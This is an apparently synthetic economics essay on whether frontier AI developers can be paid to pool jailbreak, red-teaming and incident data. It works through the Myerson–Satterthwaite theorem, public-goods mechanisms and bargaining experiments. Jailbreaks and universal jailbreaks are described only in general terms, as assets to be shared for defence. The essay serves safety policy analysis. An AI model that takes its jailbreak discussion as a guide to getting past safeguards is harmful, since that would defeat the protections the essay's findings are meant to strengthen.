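# Can AI developers be paid to pool red-teaming and incident data efficiently? The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and voluntary public goods

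## What would be pooled, and what makes a pool efficient, voluntary and self-financing

A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each spends money to learn how its own models fail, including how users get around the safeguards, what attackers try and what has already gone wrong. Most of this knowledge stays inside the company, though much of it would help the other developers. A pool is an arrangement under which developers share this knowledge with one another. It can rely on goodwill alone, or it can pay the developers that contribute and charge those that receive.

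Whether payments can make a pool efficient is a question in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who each know something the others do not. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private and may walk away, no rule can in general ensure that every worthwhile trade happens without outside money. Whether AI developers face the same obstacle depends on what they would be trading and what the pool is required to achieve.

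### What developers hold

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a technique for writing prompts, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, such as instructions for building a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, single out universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across a wide range of harmful requests. Finding one takes skilled labour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but its experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. A developer that receives a working attack from a rival does not have to repeat the work of finding it.

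Red-teaming is the organised search for such weaknesses. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes dedicated people or teams who look for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, often by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. A red-teaming result can therefore include more than successful jailbreaks. Failed attacks are also informative, as are the test prompts, which another company can run on its own model the same day.

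Definitions of an incident differ. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a flaw as a condition that makes a breach possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. There is reason to pool near misses as well as accidents, since an engineer can learn as much from one as from the other.

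An incident record useful to a rival is also much fuller than the report a government asks for. California's frontier AI statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) creates a form for reporting the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location. The statute also lets officials share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not list other developers, though from 2027 they will be able to read the state's anonymised annual summary.

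A *finding* is any single item of these kinds that one developer could pass to another. A finding about one company's model is useful to another company mostly because attacks carry over between models. Longpre and colleagues point to flaws that affect many general-purpose systems at once, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples, so the recipient need not see every variant. Incident records help the second company avoid repeating the first one's mistake.

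However, a developer gains nothing from a finding about an attack that its safeguards already stop, and outsiders can't easily tell which developers have such safeguards.

Researchers who discover jailbreaks cannot always share them either. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the confidentiality terms leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company that the same attack works on its model. (Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this.) So the developer that received the report often decides whether to share it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability.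 However, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have exchanged jailbreak repositories under a voluntary agreement, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

### What sharing costs the holder

Unlike the seller of a house, a developer that shares a jailbreak still has it, because data can be copied. But the developer gives up an advantage and may take on some new risks.

The advantage is competitive, because fixing a vulnerability improves a rival's product, while admitting to one damages a developer's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to boast of models that withstood outside red-teaming, so acknowledging a universal jailbreak hurts them. The harm can extend beyond reputation, as when an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

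Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits may deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, because the record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Wei and Heim, drawing on nine safety-critical industries, explain that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability because people who expect a regulator to fine them do not volunteer information. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that members will rationally limit what they put into a pool if joining it triggers a duty to report to the government. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) went further and argued that without legal protection a company may have strong reasons to suppress what it knows about a risk.

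Antitrust law is another obstacle, because agreements between competitors can draw scrutiny. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) concludes that cross red-teaming and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, but a company's lawyers may want more certainty than that. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on the market, and suggests that fear of regulators may be why. Legislators could reduce this legal risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for research on safe harbours, legal provisions that would shield companies that share in good faith.

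Finally, findings can leak. A jailbreak that reaches criminals before the fix is ready does real damage, and Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of unpatched flaws gives attackers a target. The holder of a finding also faces this risk while its own model has the flaw. It can remove much of the danger to itself by waiting to share the finding until it has a fix, but its rivals' models stay vulnerable in the meantime.

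These are mostly arguments about incentives, and none of the works just named estimates the loss. The theory can be applied without an estimate, as long as the loss could be substantial and the holder knows its size better than anyone else does, and both seem likely.

### A model of one finding

Suppose one developer holds a finding. If it shares the finding with the pool it loses an amount c, which lumps together all the costs above, in money. Each other developer j gains b_j from receiving it. Counting only developers, sharing is worthwhile when the gains add up to more than the loss:

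b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n > c

The recipients' gains add up because the finding can be copied. If only one recipient could have it, as with a painting, only the largest b_j would matter. Suppose c is $5 million and two other developers would gain $4 million and $3 million. Neither would pay enough on its own to cover the holder's loss, but together they gain $7 million, so the finding should be shared.

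If everyone knew these numbers, the recipients could pay 3.5 and 2.5, the holder would receive 6 for a loss of 5, and all three would be better off. But the holder's loss depends on its own legal exposure and sales forecasts, and each recipient's gain depends on the state of its own safeguards. Each participant's privately known loss or gain is its *type*, which is c for the holder and b_j for each recipient. The holder can exaggerate its loss to get a better price, and a recipient can understate its gain so that the other one pays.

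If c is zero and everyone knows it, the holder gives the finding away, the recipients take it, and nobody needs a payment scheme. But a holder that would lose nothing can still claim a loss and demand payment if its rivals cannot be sure that c is zero.

The model simplifies by treating c as one number, although a developer might mind sharing with its closest competitor far more than with a distant one. It also assumes that each recipient knows its b_j before seeing the finding, which is reasonable for a familiar category of attack but much less so for a new one.

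### Four requirements

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns what the participants report into a decision about what they share and who pays what. The *Popular information* for the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, which went to the founders of mechanism design, describes it as a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages from the participants. An auction is a mechanism, and so is a contract that sets a fixed price per jailbreak. We might want a pool's mechanism to have four properties.

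The pool should be *efficient*, meaning that developers share every finding whose total benefit exceeds its total cost, and no others. If a finding brings gains of 4 and 3, for a total of 7, an efficient pool shares it when the cost c is 5 but not when c is 8.

It should be *incentive compatible*: each participant does best by reporting its type truthfully, provided the others do. Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the idea to a 1972 paper by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. A pool could pay the holder exactly the loss it reports and split the cost among the recipients in proportion to the gains they report. If everyone is honest, this rule is efficient, leaves nobody worse off and needs no subsidy. But it isn't incentive compatible, because an honest holder makes no profit and can do better by exaggerating. If the holder claims a loss of 6.5 when its true loss is 5, the claim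 is still below the recipients' 7, so the finding is still shared and the holder makes 1.5. Sometimes an exaggerated claim will be too high and prevent the deal, but the holder loses nothing by this, since an honest report would have earned it no profit.

The pool should be *individually rational*, the technical term for voluntary. Each participant, knowing its own type, expects to do at least as well inside the pool as outside. Knowing its type matters because a developer may be willing to join before it learns its loss from sharing, but not after. Suppose a pool obliges members to share at a flat price of 7, and a developer's loss is equally likely to be 2 or 10. Before it knows which, it expects an average loss of 6 and is glad to sign. Once it learns that the loss is 10, it would lose 3 by joining and would refuse. Individual rationality here requires that the developer be willing to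 join after it learns its loss, which is the right condition for a developer that has already read its own red-teaming logs when it is invited. Developers might sign before they have done the testing, but if they remain free to leave, the pool must still meet this condition once they have the results.

The pool should also be *budget balanced*, meaning that the participants' net payments equal the pool's costs, with no outside money. A pool that pays the holder 7 and collects 5 from the recipients needs another 2 from outside.

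### Why it is enough to study questionnaires

Real companies bargain directly or through lawyers, make take-it-or-leave-it offers and trade favours, rather than reporting their c and b_j on a form. A general proof would have to cover every procedure they could invent, which might seem impossible.

A result from the 1970s, the revelation principle, makes it manageable. In an equilibrium of any procedure, no developer can do better by changing its behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Each developer's behaviour follows from its type; for example, its loss determines the offer it makes. A *direct mechanism* can therefore replace the procedure. Each developer reports its type, and the mechanism does what a developer of that type would have done in the original procedure. Honest reports produce the same outcome as before. No developer gains by lying, because a lie only makes the mechanism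 act as another type would have acted, and the developer could have acted that way in the original procedure but had no reason to.

Suppose a holder haggles with a single recipient by naming a take-it-or-leave-it price p, and c and b are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The recipient accepts if b is at least p, which happens with probability (10 − p)/10, so the holder's expected gain is (p − c)(10 − p)/10. This is largest at p = (10 + c)/2, so a holder with a loss of 2 names a price of 6.

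In the direct version, the holder reports c and the recipient reports b. The price is (10 + c)/2, and the finding moves to the recipient if b is at least that much. Suppose the holder's true loss is 2. If it reports 2, the price is 6, and it gains a margin of 4 with probability 0.4, or 1.6 on average. If it reports 4, the price is 7, and it gains a margin of 5 with probability 0.3, or 1.5 on average, so it does better by telling the truth.

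This mechanism is incentive compatible, individually rational and budget balanced, but it is not efficient. A recipient that would gain 5 from a finding refuses the price of 6, so the finding is not shared, even though the other company would lose only 2 by sharing it. A different procedure might do better, but to find out we need only check the direct mechanisms in which each company does best by reporting truthfully. If none of those meets all four requirements, no negotiation, exchange or points system will meet them in equilibrium either.

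The principle is a tool for proofs, not a recommendation to run pools by asking participants to report their private information. A direct mechanism can also have equilibria in which participants lie, and it relies on whoever runs it to follow the announced rule even after learning that information.

### Whose gains count

So far, efficiency has counted only developers' interests, but people outside the industry also have a stake, often a larger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure: many of the potential harms of AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in preventing them. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate imagery of a person without their consent, the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim.

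Sharing therefore has two efficient levels. The narrower one counts only developers' profits, so a developer should share when the b_j add up to more than c. The wider one also counts users and the people whom misuse would harm. Suppose sharing a jailbreak would cost its holder 5, two rivals would gain 2 and 1 from it, and the public would gain 20 from safer models. The holder should keep it if only profits count, since 3 is less than 5, but should share it if the public's gain also counts, since the total is then 23.

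The wider count also changes what goes into c. If a shared record leads a court to award damages, the holder loses that money but a victim receives it, so apart from the lawyers' fees, the damages are a transfer rather than a cost to society.

The public does not always gain from sharing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that if competitors exchange some kinds of commercially sensitive information, such as pricing plans, they could compete less, at their customers' expense. For jailbreaks and incident records, the usual worry is that developers share too little.

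The theorems of mechanism design apply to participants, who report a type, may refuse to join, and pay or get paid. The public does none of these things in a pool of developers. A pool could therefore meet all four requirements for its members and still leave unshared many findings that the public would want shared. A government could pay on the public's behalf, but budget balance rules out money from outside the pool.

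## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applied to one dataset and two developers

When the holder named a take-it-or-leave-it price, some worthwhile findings went unshared. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under certain conditions, no other procedure can fully solve this problem.

Take a developer with a dataset of jailbreaks and one rival that might want it. As before, the holder loses c by sharing and the recipient gains b. The theorem concerns an object that leaves the seller's hands, but only c and b enter the mathematics, so it doesn't matter that the holder of a dataset keeps a copy. The conditions are these:

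- Each developer knows its own number but not the other's, and learning the other's would not change its own.
- The two numbers are statistically independent, so a high loss for the holder says nothing about the recipient's gain.
- The loss can fall anywhere in one interval and the gain anywhere in another, with positive probability density throughout. Both developers know how likely each value is.
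- The intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether sharing is worthwhile.
- Both developers are risk neutral, and their utility is linear in money: an extra dollar is worth the same to them however rich they are and whether or not the deal goes through.
- Either may refuse to take part after learning its own number.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions no mechanism is at once incentive compatible, individually rational and efficient.

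This result depends on the right to refuse. As Myerson and Satterthwaite recount, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms that are efficient, need no subsidy and give each participant reason to report honestly if they expect the others to do the same. But some types expect to lose by taking part, so they would refuse if they could.

### Why honest reports cost more than the deal earns

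Suppose the data changes hands whenever the recipient's reported gain exceeds the holder's reported loss. The pool then pays the holder the reported gain and charges the recipient the reported loss. Neither developer can change its own price by lying. A lie can only cause a deal that hurts the liar or prevent one that would help it, so both report honestly. If the holder's loss c is 2 and the recipient's gain b is 7, the holder receives 7 and the recipient pays 2, so each comes out 5 ahead. The deal creates only 5 in total, so the pool loses 5.

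*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) bases its proof on this rule, which is a Groves mechanism. The pool can recover part of the deficit by charging a flat fee for joining, since this does not affect what anyone reports. But a developer won't join if the fee is more than it expects to earn. The fee is therefore limited by the worst-placed types, the holder with the highest possible loss and the recipient with the lowest possible gain. When the intervals overlap, the fees these two would accept never cover the deficit.

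A cleverer payment rule would not cost less, because truthful reporting requires that some types earn a particular amount more than others. Suppose the recipient's gain is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. An efficient mechanism then shares with probability 0.7 when the holder reports a loss of 3. If a holder with a loss of 2 also reported 3, it would earn 1 more than a holder with a loss of 3 each time the deal went through, or 0.7 more on average. To get a truthful report, the mechanism must therefore let the holder with a loss of 2 earn at least 0.7 more than the holder with a loss of 3. This extra is an *information rent*. It can't exceed 0.8, or the holder with a loss of 3 would report 2. As the two losses get closer together, these bounds converge, so the rule for which deals go through determines how much more each type earns than the next.

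To add up the rents, let F_1(t) be the probability that the holder's loss is below t, and F_2(t) the probability that the recipient's gain is below t. Under efficient sharing, a holder with a loss of t shares with probability 1 − F_2(t), and a recipient with a gain of t receives the data with probability F_1(t). If a holder with the largest possible loss and a recipient with the smallest possible gain earn no rent, the holder's average rent is the integral of (1 − F_2(t))F_1(t) over the range of possible losses. The recipient's average rent is the integral of the same expression over the range of possible gains.

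The expected gain from sharing is also an integral of this expression, but it covers the two ranges together and counts each value of t once. (The expression is the probability that t lies between c and b, and a deal that creates 5 has a stretch of length 5 between them.) The two rents count the overlap twice, and the deal pays for it only once. The shortfall is

∫ (1 − F_2(t)) F_1(t) dt, from the lowest possible gain to the highest possible loss.

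This is the smallest subsidy that makes efficient sharing possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that an outsider can't lower the average subsidy by making it depend on what the developers report.

Longer negotiations don't help either. Ausubel and colleagues explain that the theorem also covers bargaining over time if both sides discount the future at the same rate. Two developers might eventually agree on every worthwhile deal but still lose part of the gain by agreeing late.

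### Selling one jailbreak dataset

Suppose the loss and the gain are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $10 million. Sharing is worthwhile half the time, and when it is, the gain exceeds the loss by 1/3 on average. The expected net gain from efficient sharing is therefore 1/6, or about $1.67 million.

Here F_1(t) is t and 1 − F_2(t) is 1 − t, so the minimum subsidy is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is also 1/6. The outsider has to contribute as much value as the deal is expected to create. It cannot recover any of this through joining fees, because a holder with a loss of 1 and a recipient with a gain of 0 cannot gain from any deal and would refuse to pay a fee. The subsidy isn't destroyed, since the developers keep it as profit.

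Without a subsidy, the developers have to give up some worthwhile deals. In this example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that b must exceed c by at least 1/2 on average among the deals that go through, whatever the bargaining rules. Under efficient sharing, the average is only 1/3. Dropping the smallest deals raises the average with the least loss, and the best feasible rule is to share only if b exceeds c by at least 1/4, or $2.5 million. This rule abandons the 44% of worthwhile deals with the smallest gains and yields an expected gain of 9/64 out of the possible 1/6, or about 84%.

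A simple game studied by the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson can achieve this. The two sides name prices at the same time. If the recipient's offer is at least as high as the holder's asking price, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. In one equilibrium the holder asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the recipient offers 2b/3 + 1/12, where c is the holder's loss from sharing and b is the recipient's gain, both in units of $10 million. A holder that would lose $2 million asks for about $3.8 million. A recipient that would gain $7 million offers $5.5 million, and they settle at about $4.7 million. But a recipient that would gain $4 million offers only $3.5 million and doesn't get the data, although sharing it would have created a net gain of $2 million.

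The table compares this game with other procedures, using the same distributions.

| Procedure | The developers share when | Chance of sharing | Part of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient sharing, with a subsidy of 1/6 | b exceeds c | 50% | 100% |
| Splitting the difference | b exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 28% | 84% |
| The holder names a price | b is at least (1 + c)/2 | 25% | 75% |
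| Fixed price of 1/2 | c is at most 1/2 and b at least 1/2 | 25% | 75% |
| A broker that maximises its own profit | b exceeds c by at least 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |

The last row suggests that a commercial marketplace for jailbreak data would not solve the problem. If developers could trade only through a profit-seeking broker, the broker would profit most by setting its selling price far above its buying price, which would block many worthwhile deals. It would also take half of the gain from the deals that still went through.

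The 84% is also fragile. The game has many other equilibria, including one in which the holder always asks for 1, the recipient always offers 0, and they never trade. Even in the equilibrium that yields the 84%, the developers must be able to turn down deals they know are worthwhile. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that with probability 7/32 the developers can infer from the two prices that the gain from trade is positive but below 1/4, and the rules then forbid the deal. Two developers that deal with each other regularly would be tempted to try again. If they expect a second round, they have less reason to name reasonable prices in the first.

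### When developers know in advance that sharing pays

Now suppose the holder's loss lies between 0 and 1 and the recipient's gain between 2 and 3. A fixed price of 1.5 leaves both sides better off whatever the exact loss and gain, so they always share, which is efficient. Any other price from 1 to 2 works too. Both developers still have private information, but it no longer affects whether they should share, so they don't need to reveal it.

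Developers can rarely be sure that the recipient would gain more from a single jailbreak than the holder would lose by sharing it, since the recipient's safeguards may already stop the attack. They are more likely to be sure if the holder has already fixed its own model and removed details that could identify it or help a plaintiff, because this limits the holder's possible loss. It also helps if the holder knows that the same kind of attack has just succeeded against the recipient, because then the recipient's gain can't be close to zero.

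The theorem also requires both developers to have private information. If everyone knew that the holder would lose exactly 1, the pool could set the price at 1 and let the recipient decide. The recipient would buy whenever its gain exceeded 1, which is efficient. The pool would have to impose this price, because a holder free to set its own would ask for more. Ausubel and colleagues note that if both c and b were known, and the developers were unsure only about how long the other could hold out, any price between c and b would work. They add that efficient trade may be possible when the two types are correlated.

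Little efficiency is lost when the two ranges overlap only slightly. Suppose the holder's loss is still between 0 and 1 and the recipient's gain is between 0.9 and 1.9, with all values in each range equally likely. The theorem still rules out full efficiency without a subsidy, but the minimum subsidy is only about a tenth of the expected net gain from sharing. A fixed price of 0.95 captures about 95% of that net gain with no subsidy. If the recipient's gain is instead between 0.5 and 1.5, the minimum subsidy rises to about half of the expected net gain, and a fixed price of 0.75 captures about 81%. A pool's efficiency therefore depends on how much the ranges overlap, and the pool could reduce the overlap by sorting findings into classes and setting a price for each.

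Myerson and Satterthwaite use a counterexample to show why the theorem needs its density condition. Suppose the holder's loss is either 1 or 4, and the recipient's gain is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. Sharing is worthwhile only when the loss is 1 and the gain is 3. Selling at a price of 2 whenever both are willing produces exactly those deals, even though the ranges overlap from 1 to 3. Two developers might come close to this if the holder's loss depended almost entirely on whether it had fixed the flaw, and the recipient's gain on whether the attack worked on its model. If there is even a small chance of every value in between, no mechanism is fully efficient, but a price of 2 would still produce most of the worthwhile deals.

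### Whether risk aversion rescues efficiency

The theorem assumes the parties care only about their average gain in money. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that two privately informed parties can sometimes trade efficiently without a subsidy. In the original model, trade creates value only by moving the object to whoever values it more. If a party's willingness to pay for the object rises with its wealth, or if the parties are risk averse, they can also gain by agreeing on a lottery that decides who gets the object and how much money each has. These gains can cover the information rents.

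In the simplest example, a person's utility is the money they hold, multiplied by 1 + θ if they also have the object, where θ is their private type. Suppose the seller has $6 and the buyer has $4. A lottery gives the object and all $10 to the seller with probability 0.6 and to the buyer with probability 0.4. A seller with θ = 0.5 has a utility of 6 × 1.5 = 9 before the lottery and an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 × 1.5 = 9 from taking part. A buyer with the same θ goes from 4 to an expected 6. The odds don't depend on what anyone reports, so nobody can gain by lying. The outcome is also efficient, because with this kind of utility money is worth more to someone who has the object, so the same person should hold both.

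No developer would bet all its money on a lottery for a jailbreak dataset. The general result is less extreme, but it still relies on lotteries and requires that the parties' utility not depend too heavily on their private information. Garratt and Pycia acknowledge that the scope for efficient trade shrinks as preferences approach those in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. In the 2023 version of the paper, they also report that two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information, under empirically grounded assumptions about risk aversion.

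For large companies, I expect the original assumption to be close to the truth in most deals, but the answer to the report's question depends on the sums involved.

 

A company that takes in billions of dollars a year values each additional million about equally, and the profit a finding would add doesn't depend on how much cash the company holds. Risk aversion could matter more when the developer holding the finding fears a ruinous lawsuit or the shutdown of a flagship model. Even then, the developers would have to let chance decide whether they share a security finding, and their boards and regulators would be reluctant to accept that.

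Risk aversion can also help without a lottery. Garratt and Pycia cite Chatterjee and Samuelson's result that the split-the-difference game approaches full efficiency as the players become infinitely risk averse. A player that is more afraid of losing the deal has less reason to hold out for a better price. But this result describes an extreme case, and large developers are probably closer to risk neutral.

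### How much real bargaining loses

The theorem gives the best that self-interested parties could do in equilibrium, but real people might do better or worse. *The sealed-bid mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight laboratory experiments on the split-the-difference game. Subjects captured a large portion of the possible gains, and their prices broadly followed the equilibrium described above, in which each price rises linearly with the player's own value.

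People bargain even more efficiently when they can talk first. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that communication, especially face to face, raised efficiency above the equilibrium level. Pairs used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both sides' values. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that people misreport whenever it benefits them. Security engineers at rival developers who know and trust one another might also be more candid than the theory assumes, but a deal over a valuable dataset would probably also involve lawyers, who might be less candid.

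Subjects can also trade inefficiently even when full efficiency is possible. In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) gave sellers a cost of 10 or 70 and buyers a value of 30 or 90, each equally likely. With only two values on each side, the split-the-difference game has a fully efficient equilibrium. Yet pairs traded only 85% of the time when the possible gain was 80, and about half the time when it was 20. Overall, they captured roughly three-quarters of the available gain. In separate sessions, three minutes of face-to-face conversation raised this to 88%. A pool could therefore have an efficient equilibrium and still lose a substantial part of the gain.

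A subsidy may also achieve less than the theory predicts. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) had 40 students bargain for 50 rounds under the payment rule from the proof. The buyer paid the seller's stated price, the seller received the buyer's, and the experimenters covered the difference. Honesty was the best strategy whatever the other side did, and the instructions explained that a player's own offer affected only whether a deal took place. The students still shaded their offers. Parco and Murphy also point out that the two sides can exploit the rule. If the seller always asks for nothing and the buyer always offers the maximum, every deal goes through, even a wasteful one, and the sponsor pays the largest possible subsidy. Two developers that dealt with each other repeatedly might well discover this.

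The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from wholesale used-car sales. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 attempted sales at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. Each car is first auctioned with a secret reserve price. If the bidding stops below the reserve, the highest bidder and the seller can bargain, usually by telephone through the auction house. Larsen used the auction prices to estimate what buyers would pay, and used sellers' responses to those prices to put upper and lower bounds on what sellers would accept.

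When the seller was a car dealer, perfectly efficient bargaining would have created $2,442 to $5,045 in value per negotiation, and the actual bargaining lost 17–23% of this. For cars sold by rental companies, banks and other large institutions, the loss was 12–20%. In more than half of the failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

Very little of this loss was unavoidable under the theorem. Larsen estimates that the best feasible mechanism would have fallen short of full efficiency by only $9–59 per negotiation, because buyers usually valued the cars much more than sellers did. The rest may come from back-and-forth bargaining or from traders settling into a poor equilibrium. The best feasible mechanism is also hard to use, because its designer must know how both sides' values are distributed. Larsen warns that the textbook example with uniform values may be a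 poor guide to real markets.

The unavoidable loss for jailbreak data may differ from the 16% in the uniform example, and could be much smaller if findings are usually worth far more to the recipient than the holder loses by sharing them. But the car traders wasted a sizeable part of the gain even though they were professionals with price guides and long experience of similar deals, and developers have no comparable market to learn from.

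They also lack the auction, which selects the buyer willing to pay the most before bargaining starts. When Larsen simulated bargaining between a seller and a randomly chosen buyer, the loss rose to 39–45%. This simulation may be the closer comparison for a finding meant for every member of a pool, including those that need it least, but it extrapolates from the lowest auction prices in the data.

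Mediators also affect whether negotiations succeed. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang examined tens of thousands of used-car negotiations that a third-party company's employees mediated by phone. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers, and they did so by helping the two sides agree faster rather than by pressing those who disagreed to keep negotiating. A pool might therefore gain as much from a skilled mediator as from a better pricing formula.

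## More than two developers: sharing as a public good with private values

A pool usually has several recipients. Once the holder releases a finding to every member, each can use it without leaving less for the others, and members that paid little get the same finding as members that paid a lot. Economists call such a finding a public good. Each recipient is more tempted to understate what the finding is worth to it than in a two-party deal, because the others may pay enough without its contribution.

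Suppose three developers could each receive a finding held by a fourth company. Each would gain either $1 million or $3 million, with equal probability. The gains are independent, and each developer knows only its own. Everyone knows that releasing the finding would cost the holder $4.5 million. The pool reimburses this loss, so only the recipients have private information. If the holder's loss were private too, the pool would also face the two-party problem. Any recipient can veto the release, in which case nobody pays or receives anything.

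The three gains add up to 3, 5, 7 or 9, so release is worthwhile unless all three are low. Efficient release therefore happens 7/8 of the time and creates an average net gain of 1.6875.

Obvious ways of dividing the cost fail. Under an equal split, each developer pays 1.5, so a developer that gains only 1 would veto it. If developers instead pay in proportion to the gains they report, a developer with a high gain has an incentive to understate it, because it expects about 1.6 from claiming a low gain and about 1.0 from reporting honestly.

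### Charging each developer for its effect on the others

In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a mechanism that charges each participant for the expected effect of its report on everyone else. Kenneth Arrow found the same mechanism independently.

In the example, the three developers first agree to split the cost equally, at 1.5 each. A developer that reports 3 instead of 1 changes the decision only if both others report 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The release then goes ahead, and the other two each pay 1.5 for something worth 1. Together they lose 1, so the expected harm to them is 0.25. The mechanism charges this amount to any developer that reports a high gain and divides the money between the other two.

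A high-gain developer that claimed a low gain would save the 0.25 charge but lose 0.375 on average, because a quarter of the time it would prevent a release worth 1.5 to it after its share of the cost. A low-gain developer that exaggerated would pay the charge and cause releases that hurt it. Both do best by telling the truth, so the pool releases exactly the right findings and the payments exactly cover the cost.

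For n participants, let E_i(t_i) be the total that the others expect to gain, after their shares of the cost, when participant i reports t_i. Besides its share of the cost, i receives

E_i(t_i) − [the sum of E_j(t_j) over all the others] / (n − 1).

The first term gives i a reason to count the others' gains as its own. The second does not depend on i's report, so it gives i no reason to lie. Each E_i is paid out once and collected once, so the transfers sum to zero. In the example, E is 1.25 for a low report and 1 for a high one, a difference equal to the 0.25 charge.

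However, the low-gain developer expects to lose 0.25 by taking part, so it refuses. Three-quarters of the time it pays 1.5 for a finding worth 1, an average loss of 0.375, and it gets back only 0.125 on average from the others' charges. Before learning its gain, the same developer would have expected a profit of 0.5625 and signed. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, finds the same pattern for public goods in general. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, credit Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin with an early version of the point, also from 1979.

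A larger charge would move more money to the low-gain developers. But if the charge exceeded 0.375, high-gain developers would stop reporting honestly, and even at 0.375 a low-gain developer expects to lose 0.1875.

### A test for whether any voluntary scheme can work

A quite different mechanism might satisfy everyone. In *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms*, Makowski and Mezzetti (1994) found a general way to tell whether one exists. Krishna and Perry and, separately, Steven Williams extended their method.

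In the two-party proof, the payment rule gave each side a net benefit equal to the whole gain, and joining fees could not cover the resulting deficit. The same reasoning extends to n participants. If each receives a net benefit equal to the whole gain, the deficit is n − 1 times the gain, because the gain exists only once. Makowski and Mezzetti show that an efficient, voluntary and balanced mechanism exists if and only if the fees that even the most reluctant types would accept can cover this deficit.

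Schemes of this kind are called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) schemes. Krishna and Perry's test uses the VCG scheme that leaves the most reluctant type of each participant with exactly its outside option. Some mechanism meets all four requirements if and only if that scheme is expected at least to break even.

The negative half follows from information rents. When types are independent and can take any value in an interval, the payments in two truthful mechanisms that lead to the same findings being shared can differ, on average, only by a flat fee for each participant. The VCG scheme in the test charges the highest flat fee that the most reluctant type will accept, so no efficient mechanism can collect more on average.

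For the positive half, Krishna and Perry start from the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism and add flat payments between participants. All but one end up as well off as under the VCG scheme, and the last also receives the expected surplus. The budget balances for every set of reports, not only on average. It can also balance this way when the pool gives up some efficiency. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) uses the standard result that, with independent types, a mechanism that covers its costs on average can be turned into one whose budget balances every time.

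A public good usually fails the test. Suppose each developer's gain could be anything from zero upwards. A developer with no gain will pay nothing, so the VCG scheme can charge a developer only when its report changes the decision. Even then, it can charge only the part of the cost that the others' gains don't cover. If three developers each gain 2 and the cost is 4.5, any two of them gain 4 in total, so each developer pays 0.5 and the scheme collects 1.5. If each gains 3, any two developers' gains already cover the cost, so no single report changes the decision and the scheme collects nothing. Krishna and Perry prove that such payments fall short of the cost on average whenever there is some chance that release is strictly worthwhile.

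The pool passes the test if even the lowest possible gains cover the cost. If every developer in the example were sure to gain at least 1.5, they would all accept an equal split of the cost.

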